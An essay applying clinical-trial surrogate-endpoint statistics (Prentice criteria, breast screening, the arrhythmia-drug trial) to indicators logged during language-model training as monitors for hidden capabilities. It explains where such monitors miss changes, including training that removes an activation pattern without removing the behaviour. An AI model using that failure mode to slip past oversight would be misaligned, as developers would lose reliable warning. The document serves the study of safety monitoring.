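# When indicators tracked during training can stand in for hidden changes in capability

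## What a surrogate is, in a clinical trial and in a training run

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that researchers use in place of an outcome that is slow, costly or hard to observe. Cardiologists testing a new drug often measure blood pressure, because it can fall within weeks, while a fall in strokes may take years to show. AI developers likewise log many quantities while a model trains. Most are easy to record, whereas testing what the model can do takes time and covers only the capabilities that somebody thought to test. When one of these quantities jumps halfway through training, or stays flat throughout, the developer can infer whether an untested capability has changed only if the quantity is a good surrogate for that capability. Clinical statisticians have a well-developed theory of what makes a surrogate good, and a record of surrogates that led them to wrong conclusions.

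The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's glossary, the *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), defines a surrogate endpoint as one that trials use in place of a direct measure of "how a patient feels, functions, or survives". That outcome is the true endpoint, T, the surrogate is S, and the intervention, Z, is whatever the trial changes and compares, usually a drug. The glossary grades surrogates by the evidence behind them, as candidate, reasonably likely or validated, and a surrogate is validated only for a defined context. Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, set a stricter test, under which S counts as a surrogate only if T does not depend on Z once S is known. In AI training, an indicator is any quantity that a developer logs during training, and under the glossary's grading it is a candidate surrogate until somebody validates it.

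### Runs, seeds and checkpoints

A language model is a network with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network processes text in batches and, at each position, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). After each batch, an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probabilities of the correct tokens, the ones that actually came next. The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5 and 3.0 if the model gave it 0.05, so a falling loss means better prediction.

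A run is one such process from start to finish. The recipe is everything the developer chooses for it, including data, architecture, optimiser settings and training method. The seed is the random number that starts the run and fixes the initial weights, among other things, so two runs of one recipe with different seeds produce different models. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model partway through a run. Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model, usually on a smaller and narrower dataset. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes an input; they change with every input, whereas a finished model's weights are fixed. Researchers can read activations at any checkpoint, for instance with a probe, which is a small classifier that predicts some property from them. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, cautions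 that a successful probe shows a correlation, and that the model may not use the information the probe finds.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that the random seed can affect whether and when a model learns a task. The study used Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds per size and 154 checkpoints per run. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had already appeared once in the text. At the two largest sizes, all ten models learned it. At smaller sizes, some models never did, and the others learned it at widely different points in training. Within a run, the probability of the right answer stayed very small and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Pretraining loss improves smoothly,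 so a developer who watched only the loss curve would have had little warning of the jump.

That skill was easy to see because somebody tested for it. A hidden capability is something a model can do, or can be brought to do with little effort, that ordinary evaluation does not show. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced one in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*. They trained small image-generating models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. The researchers could make the models draw small blue circles by altering their internal representations well before the models did so on request. Park and colleagues compare this to a bilingual person who normally speaks one language and has to be prompted to use the other. Cases like this are much of the reason for wanting internal indicators.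 Kendiukhov likens studying a finished model to an autopsy and argues for monitoring training for precursors of unsafe behaviour, while there is still time to intervene.

### From patients to runs

König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, cast training experiments in the language of clinical trials. They treat a change to a recipe as a treatment and define its effect as

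τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ],

where ψ is the recipe, a the change (more mathematical text in the data, say), y the outcome (a score on a reasoning test) and ∅ the recipe left alone. König and colleagues count the seed as part of the recipe. Keeping the two apart brings the parallel with medicine out better, since the developer chooses the recipe and the seed is luck, and the expectation E is then an average over seeds.

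| In a clinical trial | In training |
|---|---|
| A patient | One run |
| Variation among patients on the same treatment | Variation among seeds of one recipe |
| The treatment (Z) | A change to the recipe |
| A trial with a treated and a control group | A comparison of two recipes, several runs of each |
| Readings at successive clinic visits | Checkpoints of one run |
| Survival (T) | A capability or disposition |
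| Blood pressure or tumour response (S) | An indicator, such as the loss or an activation-based score |
| A meta-analysis of many trials | Many recipe changes, each measured on both S and T |

The row about checkpoints is the easiest to get wrong. Ten seeds with 154 checkpoints each give 1,540 readings, but each seed corresponds to one patient, so this is like having many readings from only ten patients. Medical researchers often face this problem. *Validation of video-based event detection against laboratory-standard biomechanical measures* had 76 recorded trials of movement from eight people, and its analysis had to allow for clustering because the 76 trials were not independent. One remedy, which *Correlation Coefficients for a Study with Repeated Measures* takes from the statisticians Bland and Altman, is to average each person's readings first and correlate the averages. This shows whether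 people who are high on one measure tend to be high on the other, but not whether the two measures rise and fall together within a person.

The analogy between clinical trials and training runs is strained in several places, most plainly in sample size. The cancer meta-analyses that Buyse, Saad and colleagues (2022) discuss in *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* each pool between 1,744 and 21,480 patients. *PolyPythias (2025)*, a public collection with ten seeds at each of five Pythia sizes, has only fifty runs, on models that are tiny by current standards. *When Do Attention Circuits Form? (2026)* followed three models of about a billion weights and cautions that its findings are "what these specific runs produced". König and colleagues note that a frontier developer can train a model only once, so there is no control group and no average over seeds.

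Researchers have looked for substitutes that take less compute. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities (2025)* simulated independent runs by resetting the top layer of a finished model and continuing training, 80 times for each mixture of data. The 80 copies share everything below that layer, so they may well vary less than 80 runs from scratch. More often, researchers train small models and extrapolate to larger ones. This assumes that a recipe change has the same effect (or a predictably different one) at both scales, and it cannot work for a capability that appears only above a certain size.

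A recipe change can also alter what the indicator means. This has no good parallel in a blood-pressure trial, because the drug acts on the patient and not on the pressure cuff. Changing how text is split into tokens changes what a given loss value means. A training method that penalises a particular pattern of activations may remove the pattern without removing the behaviour. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, found a version of this problem in small networks that first memorise their training examples and only much later generalise from them. Under the normal recipe, the overall size of the weights predicted generalisation in advance. When Howe changed the recipe to hold that size fixed, the networks still generalised, but the median advance warning fell to zero.

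Finally, people act on what they measure. Buyse and colleagues point out that doctors often treat patients more aggressively when the surrogate looks bad, and that this can erase the link between S and T even for a perfect surrogate. Similarly, a developer who stops or adjusts a run after an alarm can erase the link in the record between that alarm and the change in capability it was meant to indicate.

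### Three claims about one indicator

"The indicator tracks the capability" can mean three different things, and they need different evidence.

It may mean that S and T move together during one run. This is weak evidence, because almost everything trends during training. For example, the step counter rises through every run and so do most capabilities, so the two correlate strongly, but the step counter wouldn't help anyone decide whether a new recipe produces a more dangerous model.

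Or it may mean that, among runs that share a recipe and differ only in seed, T arrives earlier in those where S rises earlier. In medicine this is called individual-level surrogacy, where S predicts T among patients. The step counter fails this test because at any given step it has the same value in every run. Howe tested a more promising candidate by training 30 small language models with an identical recipe and checking whether an internal score predicted when each would acquire a particular skill. An indicator that passes is useful for deciding which runs of a familiar recipe to inspect, and when.

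The most demanding reading, called trial-level surrogacy, is that a recipe's effect on S predicts its effect on T. Testing this requires a series of recipe changes. For each, one measures the average change in the indicator, ΔS, and in the capability, ΔT, and then checks whether ΔS would have predicted ΔT for a recipe change left out of the calculation. König and colleagues set a stricter condition for what they call a proxy outcome, which is that the two effects be equal. Equality makes sense when the proxy is a subset of the same benchmark that takes less compute to run, but it makes little sense for a loss and a success rate, which are in different units. In medicine, the effect on the surrogate only has to predict the effect on the outcome.

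Only trial-level surrogacy justifies judging a new recipe by S. Evidence from seeds does not establish it, and two of the reasons Buyse and colleagues give against the same inference in cancer apply directly to training. The first is confounding. A lucky set of starting weights might make both the indicator and the capability appear earlier, so that the two correlate across seeds although neither affects the other. A recipe change that moves only the indicator would then leave the capability unchanged. The second is a direct effect. New training data may teach the capability by a route that the indicator does not measure, so that T changes while S does not.

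Loss shows how much the claims can differ. It falls smoothly with more computation, but it can be a poor guide to how models rank on a particular kind of test. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) used loss on general web text to rank 18 models by their scores on hard reasoning tests. The average rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. A learned combination of other statistics, taken from the models' predictions on worked solutions, reached 0.81. The 18 models differ in many ways at once, so this is not a controlled comparison. The paper also tests forecasting along a training run and ranking training data as separate tasks, which is right because success at one would not have established success at the other.

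The closest equivalent to a large set of clinical trials is *DataDecide (2025)*, which trained models of 14 sizes on 25 different text datasets and saved more than 30,000 checkpoints. The 25 datasets give 300 pairs to compare, but the pairs differ only in their data. If an indicator did well on them, that would be a reason to trust it for judging data, but not yet for judging a new training method. Buyse and colleagues express the same reservation about using surrogates for drugs with a new mechanism of action.

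### False alarms and misses

An indicator used as a monitor can raise an alarm when the capability has not changed, or fail to raise one when it has. Howe defines the event as the moment the capability first crosses a fixed threshold, and the lead time as the interval from the alarm to the event. A miss is a run that reaches the event without an alarm. The false-alarm rate is the share of runs with an alarm among those in which the capability never crosses the threshold.

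Drug regulators guard mainly against false findings of benefit. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) says its error control aims to minimise the chance of "a false favorable conclusion", and the usual limit is 2.5 percent. Trial designers accept a higher risk of missing a real benefit. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical and Scientific Issues in Studying the Safety of Approved Drugs* (2012), the convention allows a false-negative rate of up to 20 percent.

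For a monitor that looks for danger, a miss matters more than a false alarm. A false alarm leads to some extra testing, while a miss lets a developer continue training or release the model in the belief that nothing has changed. The regulator also worries about letting through something that should have been stopped, but here "no effect found" is the reassuring result. The same switch happens in medicine when trials assess harms rather than benefits. *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials* cites the international guideline on trial statistics as treating missed effects as the greater concern in safety analysis. *Understanding current practice, identifying barriers and exploring priorities for adverse event analysis* reports that *The New England Journal of Medicine* accepts false-positive rates above 5 percent for harms because such findings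 may signal a problem. Some surrogates are used only to warn of harm. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group lists one, a prolonged QT interval on an electrocardiogram, which doctors use as a warning of a dangerous heart rhythm.

The probability at which a developer should investigate depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a needless investigation. Let p be the probability that the capability has changed, A the harm from a needless investigation and M the harm from a miss. Investigating is the better choice when pM exceeds (1 − p)A, or equivalently when p is greater than A/(A + M). If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a needless investigation, the developer should investigate once the probability passes 1 percent. The Institute of Medicine says that the certainty a regulator needs about a drug's harms depends on the consequences, and that less than 50 percent is sometimes enough. Howe,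 by contrast, caps false alarms at 5 percent and then looks for the longest lead time, which is closer to how drugs are approved.

Low miss rates are also hard to demonstrate with few runs. A rule that gave warning in ten runs out of ten could still miss about 26 percent of future cases, which is the 95 percent upper limit on its miss rate (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). Errors are even harder to count when capabilities are hidden, because an alarm that the ordinary test doesn't confirm may be false or may have detected something the test does not elicit. Park and colleagues could distinguish these cases in their image models only because they could also elicit the capability by intervening directly on the representations.

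## The Prentice criteria, worked through on breast cancer screening

Trials of breast cancer screening are slow because most of the women never develop the disease, and those who die of it may die many years after joining. *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials* (Long, Roy and colleagues, 2026) describes an early mammography trial that enrolled 62,000 women and followed them for 18 years. In the late 1980s the US National Cancer Institute asked for proposals for surrogate endpoints that would give an answer sooner. A group in Seattle began to study whether trials could count advanced breast cancers instead of breast cancer deaths. This is attractive because screening is supposed to work by finding tumours before they become advanced. Ross Prentice, a Seattle statistician, used the case in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* to work out what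 would have to be true for the substitution to be valid.

### From a definition to a condition on death rates

Prentice wanted the result of a trial on a surrogate S to carry over to the true endpoint T, whereas other statisticians at the time described a surrogate, roughly, as something easy to measure that correlates well with T. He defined a surrogate as a response for which a valid test of "the treatments do not differ in their effect on S" is also a valid test of "the treatments do not differ in their effect on T". Such a surrogate can show that screening changes breast cancer mortality, but need not show by how much. Prentice considered requiring the size of the effect as well, but thought a qualitative link would be much easier to apply.

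To make the definition checkable, he turned it into a condition on the hazard rate, λ. This is the rate at which women who are still alive and under observation at time t die of breast cancer. The condition is

λ(t; S, Z) = λ(t; S),

where S is a woman's surrogate history up to time t and Z is the screening programme to which the trial assigned her. In words, once a researcher knows whether and when a woman received an advanced diagnosis, knowing whether she had been screened adds nothing to the prediction of her death. This is the Prentice criterion.

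The definition follows from it in three steps. First, the death rate in a screening group is an average over the women in it, with each surrogate history weighted by how common it is in that group:

λ(t; Z) = E[λ(t; S, Z)].

Second, the criterion lets us drop Z from inside the brackets, because women with the same history die at the same rate in every group. Third, if screening has no effect on S, the histories are equally common in every group, so the weights are the same. Nothing on the right-hand side then depends on Z, so the death rate is the same in every group and screening has no effect on T.

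Advanced breast cancer is a simple surrogate with only two states, since at any moment a woman either has had the diagnosis or has not. Write λ₁ for the death rate after an advanced diagnosis and λ₀ for the death rate without one. The average becomes

λ(t; Z) = λ₁(t) − [λ₁(t) − λ₀(t)] × P(no advanced diagnosis by t; Z).

Screening enters only through the last term. As long as λ₁ is larger than λ₀, a programme that keeps more women free of advanced cancer lowers the death rate, and no programme can lower the death rate in any other way. (Prentice also assumes that the two groups lose women from follow-up for advanced cancer at the same rate.)

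Statisticians say that S must be prognostic, meaning that λ₁ must differ from λ₀. If the two rates were equal, the bracket would be zero, and screening could halve the number of advanced cancers without preventing any deaths.

A surrogate with more than two states needs one further assumption, that the effects of changes in different parts of its range don't exactly cancel out. *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments* (Buyse and Molenberghs, 1998) gives an example in which they do. The surrogate has three levels, at which T occurs in 20, 50 and 80 percent of patients, whatever the treatment. In the control group, 10 percent of patients are at the lowest level, 60 percent at the middle one and 30 percent at the highest. Treatment changes these shares to 30, 20 and 50 percent, yet T occurs in 56 percent of patients in both groups. Prentice assumed that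 such exact cancellation doesn't occur. He thought this assumption would usually be harmless, but said that researchers who rely on it have to justify it from what they know about how risk depends on S.

### Where to draw the line for "advanced"

Whether the criterion holds for breast cancer screening depends on how advanced cancer is defined. Prentice gives the example of a tumour at least 2 centimetres across with some spread to the lymph nodes. The criterion has to hold separately for women outside the category and for women inside it, and one of these requirements favours a broader definition while the other favours a narrower one.

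Outside the category, the death rate must not depend on screening. In practice, the category must be broad enough that the cancers left out are hardly ever fatal. Inside the category, a woman's risk must also be the same whether or not she was screened, which calls for a narrow category. If researchers counted every invasive cancer as advanced, few deaths would occur outside the category, but an 8-millimetre tumour found by mammography would count the same as a 4-centimetre lump that a woman found herself. Screening would lower the death rate within the category by filling it with small tumours. If researchers counted only cancers that had spread to distant organs, the women in the category would be more alike, but many deaths would begin with cancers outside it, and screening could prevent some of those deaths without changing S.

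Some evidence suggests that one fairly typical definition of advanced cancer is too narrow. *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials* (Webb, Berg and colleagues, 2024) cites a study of mammography that counted a tumour as advanced if it was over 20 millimetres across or had spread to at least four lymph nodes in the armpit. Mammography was associated with a 24 percent reduction in advanced cancers and a 41 percent reduction in deaths. If a two-state surrogate meets the Prentice criterion, deaths cannot fall by a larger percentage than advanced cancers, because some deaths occur among people not counted as having advanced cancer, and screening is not supposed to change the risk of death in that group. If the two figures are right, mammography also saved lives in a way that this count of advanced cancers did not capture.

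In a recent trial, whether a screening test appeared useful depended on whether stage 3 cancers counted as advanced. The NHS-Galleri trial tested a blood test for many cancers on about 142,000 people in England, and its primary endpoint was the number of cancers diagnosed at stage 3 or 4. LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026) gives the ratio of the two groups' rates as 1.03, with a 95 percent interval from 0.92 to 1.14, so there was no sign of a reduction. But according to the NHS-Galleri announcement, diagnoses at stage 4 alone fell by more than 20 percent. Stage 4 alone meets Prentice's first requirement poorly, since people diagnosed at stage 3 also die of cancer, and a test that moves diagnoses from stage 4 to stage 3 may or may not help them.

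One could use data to choose the definition of advanced cancer that best separates women who die from women who survive. *Advanced Cancer Definition Improves Breast Cancer Mortality Prediction* (Kerlikowske, 2020) describes a study that did this and recommended counting stage II and above, on a staging system that includes prognostic features of the tumour. Good separation shows that S is prognostic, but not that screened and unscreened women at the same stage have the same risk of dying. Prentice proposed testing this with a regression that estimates the effect of screening separately for women with and without an advanced diagnosis. If the risk is the same, both coefficients should be zero.

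### Three recipes

The same arithmetic applies to training runs. Suppose S occurs in a run if an indicator crosses a fixed threshold during training, and T occurs if the finished model has some hidden capability. A developer has used recipe A for a long time and knows how often S and T each occur under it. Recipes B and C are proposed variants of A.

| Recipe | Runs with S | T among runs with S | T among runs without S | T in all runs |
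|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 50% | 10% | 18% |
| B | 60% | 50% | 10% | 34% |
| C | 20% | 50% | 30% | 34% |

For recipe A, the overall chance of T is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18. Recipe B triples the share of runs in which the indicator crosses its threshold and changes nothing else, so the overall chance of T becomes 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. The Prentice criterion holds between A and B because the chance of T is the same under both recipes for runs with S, and also for runs without S. A developer who compared how often S occurred would correctly conclude that something had changed.

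Recipe C also raises the chance of T to 0.34 (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.3). But S occurs in 20 percent of runs, as it did under A, so comparing the indicators shows no difference. Recipe C might include new data that directly affects the capability. The criterion fails in the runs without S, where the chance of T has risen from 10 to 30 percent.

One of the hypothetical screening programmes that Long and colleagues simulate is a medical equivalent. In it, 2 percent of people get a late-stage diagnosis with or without screening, but screening lowers the share of these patients who die of the cancer from 75 percent to 62.5 percent. Cancer deaths fall by about 16 percent while late-stage diagnoses do not fall. Judging the programme by late-stage diagnoses would mean overlooking this benefit, and the same pattern would lead a developer watching for a dangerous capability to overlook a harm.

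The table also shows that the criterion applies to comparisons between recipes and is a poor guide to single runs. Under recipe A, 8 percent of all runs acquire the capability without S ever occurring. The indicator would therefore miss 44 percent of the runs that acquire it, even though it is a valid surrogate in Prentice's sense for comparing A with B. Under recipe C, it would miss 71 percent.

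### The direction that the criterion guarantees

Berger (2004), in *Does the Prentice criterion validate surrogate endpoints?*, pointed out that the criterion alone supports an inference in only one direction. If the treatment affects T, it must also affect S. An effect on S does not show an effect on T, although many researchers believed it did. Suppose T occurred in 18 percent of runs whether or not S did. The criterion would hold, because the recipe makes no difference to T once S is known, but raising S from 20 to 60 percent of runs would leave T at 18 percent. Prentice's two further conditions, that S be prognostic and that its changes not cancel out, are meant to support the inference from S to T.

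A drug company needs that inference so it can measure an improvement in S and conclude that patients will live longer. When the criterion fails, that conclusion can be badly wrong. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a drug improves S but makes T worse.

A safety monitor mostly needs the inference that the criterion does guarantee. The developer wants to see that a new recipe has not changed S and conclude that it has not changed the capability, T, either. This is equivalent to Berger's statement: if every effect on T comes with an effect on S, then no effect on S means no effect on T. The inference from a change in S to a change in T matters less here, because an error only produces a false alarm. Webb and colleagues call a medical endpoint used to rule out an effect a negative surrogate. Researchers could use one to stop a screening trial early, on the grounds that a test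 with no effect on the surrogate will not reduce deaths.

The guarantee has two weak points in practice. First, it depends on the criterion holding for the new recipe, and the criterion does not hold for recipe C. Second, the developer has to establish from a limited number of runs that the new recipe has no effect on S. Suppose that S occurs in 20 percent of 50 runs under the old recipe and in 20 percent of 50 runs under a new one. The 95 percent margin on the difference is about 16 percentage points either way. If the chances of T with and without S are known to be 50 and 10 percent, a shift of 16 points in S corresponds to a shift of about 6 points in T. So the developer could rule out a rise of more than about 6 points in the capability, provided that the criterion holds.

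Oddly, this result is more precise than testing for the capability itself would give. With 50 runs per recipe and T in 18 percent of them, the margin on a direct comparison is about 15 points. In 1996, Day and Duffy found the same puzzle in breast cancer screening, where predicting deaths from tumour size was more precise than counting them. Baker, Izmirlian and Kipnis (2005) explained why in *Resolving paradoxes involving surrogate end points*. The extra precision comes from the Prentice criterion, which is assumed when predicting from S but not when counting deaths. They showed that the advantage disappears if neither estimate assumes the criterion and the earlier trial that supplies the death rates is of the same size and kind. For recipe C, the developer would wrongly conclude from the more precise estimate that T had risen by no more than 6 points, when it had risen by 16.

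### Four criteria, and the trouble with the fourth

Later statisticians turned Prentice's conditions into a checklist for a single trial. In the form that Molenberghs, Buyse and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical challenges in the evaluation of surrogate endpoints in randomized trials*, give, it has four operational criteria:

1. The treatment has a significant effect on S.
2. The treatment has a significant effect on T.
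3. S has a significant association with T.
4. S captures the full effect of the treatment on T.

*Prentice's Approach and the Meta-Analytic Paradigm* (Alonso, Molenberghs and colleagues, 2004) attributes only the last two criteria to Prentice himself. Under the first two, a trial in which the treatment did nothing cannot count in a surrogate's favour, even if S and T both stayed unchanged, as they should. This is a loss for a safety monitor, because recipe changes that had no effect are probably the most common kind of evidence a developer has. Buyse and Molenberghs also showed, with the example of cancelling effects, that the criteria are equivalent to Prentice's definition only when S and T both have two states.

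The fourth criterion has drawn the most criticism. To check it, researchers estimate the effect of the treatment on T after adjusting for S, and hope to find none. But with too little data, the test may miss a real effect. Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin (1992) made this objection in *Statistical Validation of Intermediate Endpoints for Chronic Diseases*, and concluded that finding no effect is only a weak form of validation. Buyse and Molenberghs said more bluntly that the criterion requires researchers to prove a null hypothesis.

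A bad surrogate could easily pass, as recipe C illustrates. Suppose a developer trains ten models with recipe A and ten with recipe C, and tests them all for the capability. About eight runs of each recipe will lack S. The capability should appear in about one of those runs under A and two or three under C. No statistical test could reliably tell these results apart, so the developer would probably find no significant violation of the fourth criterion, even though the chance of T without S is three times as high under C as under A.

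Freedman and colleagues illustrated the problem with a trial of cholestyramine, a drug that lowers cholesterol, which followed 3,806 middle-aged men with high cholesterol for an average of 7.4 years. In their analysis, 8.8 percent of the men on placebo had a heart attack or died of coronary disease, against 6.9 percent of those on the drug. The drug's effect on the log odds of these events was −0.26. After adjustment for each man's cholesterol one year into the trial, the effect was −0.13 and no longer statistically significant. By the usual test, cholesterol had met the fourth criterion, although half of the drug's estimated effect remained.

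They therefore suggested reporting the proportion of the treatment effect that the surrogate explains:

PE = 1 − (effect after adjusting for S) / (effect before adjusting for S).

If the criterion holds exactly, the adjusted effect is zero and PE is 1. The proposed rule was to accept a surrogate if the lower end of the confidence interval for PE lay above some chosen value, such as 0.5 or 0.75. For cholestyramine, PE was 0.50 with an interval from 0.07 to 5.91, which is compatible with cholesterol explaining almost none of the drug's benefit or all of it.

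The interval is so wide because PE is a ratio whose denominator is the treatment's effect on T, which trials seldom measure precisely. In the cholestyramine trial, that effect was only about twice its standard error, so the true value could be close to zero, and dividing by a number close to zero can give almost any result. Freedman and colleagues calculated that the effect should be at least four times its standard error for PE to be reasonably informative. Even then, if the surrogate explained the whole effect, a trial would have only about a 25 percent chance of showing that it explained more than three quarters. Buyse and Molenberghs had the same problem in a trial of about 190 patients with an eye disease, where PE was 0.45 and the interval ran from −0.30 to 4.35.

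Comparing recipes A and B to this standard would take about 240 runs of each, for a capability that rises from 18 to 34 percent. PolyPythias has only fifty runs. A developer who could train several hundred models and test each one for the capability would have little need for a surrogate in that comparison. Buyse and Molenberghs make much the same point about drugs whose effect on the true endpoint is already beyond doubt.

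PE has other defects that more data would not fix. Molenberghs and colleagues show that it can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so it is not really a proportion. It also changes with the scale of measurement. In an example from Freedman and colleagues, the same data give a surrogate that explains 50 percent of the effect on one common scale and 73 percent on another. Measurement noise in the surrogate also lowers PE. A man's cholesterol varies from one reading to the next, so adjusting for a single reading removes only part of what his true level would explain, and some effect would remain even if the criterion held perfectly. The same would be true of an indicator that a developer measures at only one checkpoint, on a small sample of inputs. Statisticians now largely use other measures, such as the relative effect (the effect on T divided by the effect on S) and comparisons across many trials.

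### Valid for which interventions?

Prentice stressed that, under his definition, whether a measure is a valid surrogate depends on the treatments being compared. Blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease in a trial that compares two drugs for high blood pressure, but is unlikely to be one in a trial of drugs that lower cholesterol. How much people smoke could serve as a surrogate for lung cancer in a trial of anti-smoking education, but would be useless in a trial of a pill meant to prevent lung cancer in people who go on smoking. The cholesterol drugs and the pill act on the disease through a route that doesn't involve the surrogate.

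S is likewise a valid surrogate for comparing recipe A with recipe B but not for comparing A with C, even though the indicator and the capability are the same in both comparisons. So it makes little sense to call an indicator validated without saying which changes of recipe it is validated for.

Prentice did think that advanced cancer might serve as a surrogate for other mammography programmes if it proved a good one for comparing standard mammography with no screening. The evidence since then is fairly encouraging for breast cancer. *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials* (Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues, 2025) found a correlation of 0.79 across 13 breast screening trials between the effect on late-stage cancers and the effect on deaths, though the 95 percent interval ran from 0.49 to 0.94. Long and colleagues show, however, that chance errors in a trial's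 two estimates tend to go in the same direction. An analysis that ignores this can make a surrogate look better than it is.

Extending the surrogate from mammography to a blood test is a bigger step. Webb and colleagues note that some tumour markers enter the blood only from cancers with a poor prognosis, so a blood test may find cancers that are early-stage but will still kill. In another of Long and colleagues' hypothetical programmes, screening cuts late-stage diagnoses by an eighth, but total deaths do not change. The death rate among people with an early-stage diagnosis rises from 10 to 28 percent, because the cancers that screening moves into that group are still deadly. An early-stage diagnosis then no longer implies the same prognosis as it did in the trials that made stage look like a good surrogate.

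Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about how often his criterion would hold. Alonso and colleagues quote him explaining years later that he had proposed it to make clear that an early surrogate is directly informative about a later outcome "only in very special circumstances", not to encourage its use. His main example in 1989 was the Multiple Risk Factor Intervention Trial, which produced important differences between its two groups in blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol, but not the expected difference in deaths from heart disease. He suggested that lowering a risk factor may take a long time to give its full benefit, and may never undo the earlier damage. A man whose cholesterol has just come down would then be at higher risk than a man with the same reading whose cholesterol was never high.

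## Surrogates that failed, from heart-rhythm drugs to HDL cholesterol

In the risk-factor trial that discouraged Prentice, the surrogates improved but deaths from heart disease did not fall as expected. A trial of heart-rhythm drugs had a worse result in April of 1989, the year his paper appeared. The drugs had exactly the effect on the surrogate that doctors wanted, but more than twice as many patients died on them as on placebo.

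### Extra beats after a heart attack

Many heart attack survivors have premature beats, in which one of the heart's main pumping chambers contracts too early, often without the person noticing. Frequent premature beats were associated with a fourfold higher death rate, according to DeMets and Friedman in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. The natural explanation was that a badly timed beat could trigger a fatal rhythm. Maloney (1989), in *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, adds that the association was independent of how well the heart pumped, so premature beats did not seem to be merely a sign of a weak heart.

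Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed premature beats very effectively. Regulators had approved both for serious rhythm disorders, and during the 1980s doctors began giving them to patients with milder ones. By 1989 the manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 Americans were taking one or the other. Earlier trials had not shown that such drugs prevented deaths, but many people believed they must.

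The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial to find out. In a pilot study of about 500 patients, encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine, had suppressed premature beats without major toxicity. The main trial took people who had had a heart attack within the past two years, had at least six premature beats an hour and had few or no symptoms from them. Patients first took one or more of the drugs during a run-in period, and continued only if their premature beats fell by at least 80 percent and they tolerated the drugs without getting worse. By the end of March 1989, 2,309 people had entered the run-in and 1,727 had passed it (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Investigators then randomly assigned each of the 1,727 to the drug that had worked for them or to a matching placebo.

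This gave the surrogate a very good chance, since every patient in the treated group had already responded well on S. The planners wanted 4,400 patients, enough for a 90 percent chance of detecting a 30 percent fall in sudden deaths. They chose a one-sided test, which looks only for benefit, because they were not aiming to prove harm and believed no safety board would let a trial run long enough to prove it. The trial's independent safety board asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added an advisory boundary for harm, though DeMets and Friedman say its members did not expect to need that boundary.

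In September 1988 the board saw its first results, with the groups labelled only X and Y. In one group, 3 of 576 patients had died suddenly, against 19 of 571 in the other. These were only about 5 percent of the deaths the planners expected by the end of the trial, so the board chose not to find out which group was which and planned to meet again in six months. By early 1989 the gap had widened. The board then learned which group was on the drugs, had the treatment codes checked, asked the clinics for any unreported deaths, and in April recommended stopping encainide and flecainide. By then, 56 of 730 patients on the two drugs had died, against 22 of 725 on placebo, after an average of ten months. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high on the drugs, with a 95 percent interval from 1.6 to 4.5.

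The investigators later added the reports that had not yet come in. The final figures include eight patients whom doctors revived after a cardiac arrest, seven of them on the drugs.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Death or cardiac arrest from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other cardiac death or arrest | 17 | 5 |
| Death from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

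Late reports also changed the count for September 1988. With every event included, the split would have been 10 to 22, which is still worrying but would not have crossed the boundary for harm.

Nobody knew why the drugs killed people. Maloney mentions that such drugs can turn harmless premature beats into a lethal rhythm, or make the heart more prone to one when its blood supply is poor. Many of the extra deaths not caused by arrhythmia followed a new heart attack with shock. Fainting, heart failure and other nonfatal problems were about equally common in both groups, so a doctor would have had little warning from those either.

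A doctor who judged by their own patients would probably have concluded that suppressing premature beats worked. Across this trial and its sequel, patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress had a 41 percent lower risk of arrhythmic death than patients whose beats were hard to suppress. They were also less likely to have a history of heart failure or previous heart attacks, but after adjustment for such differences their risk was still 34 percent lower. So a good response to the drug predicted that a patient would do well, even though the drug harmed patients on average.

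*Prevalence, characteristics and significance of ventricular premature complexes and ventricular tachycardia* (Denes, Gillis and colleagues, 1991) found that the trial's patients on the drugs died more often if they had more premature beats at the start, as the original link would predict, but found no such relation on placebo. The relation may be missing on placebo because the run-in had removed the patients who responded badly, or because 26 events were too few to show it. If the difference is real, premature beats predicted death in the trial only among patients taking the drugs that made those beats a misleading surrogate.

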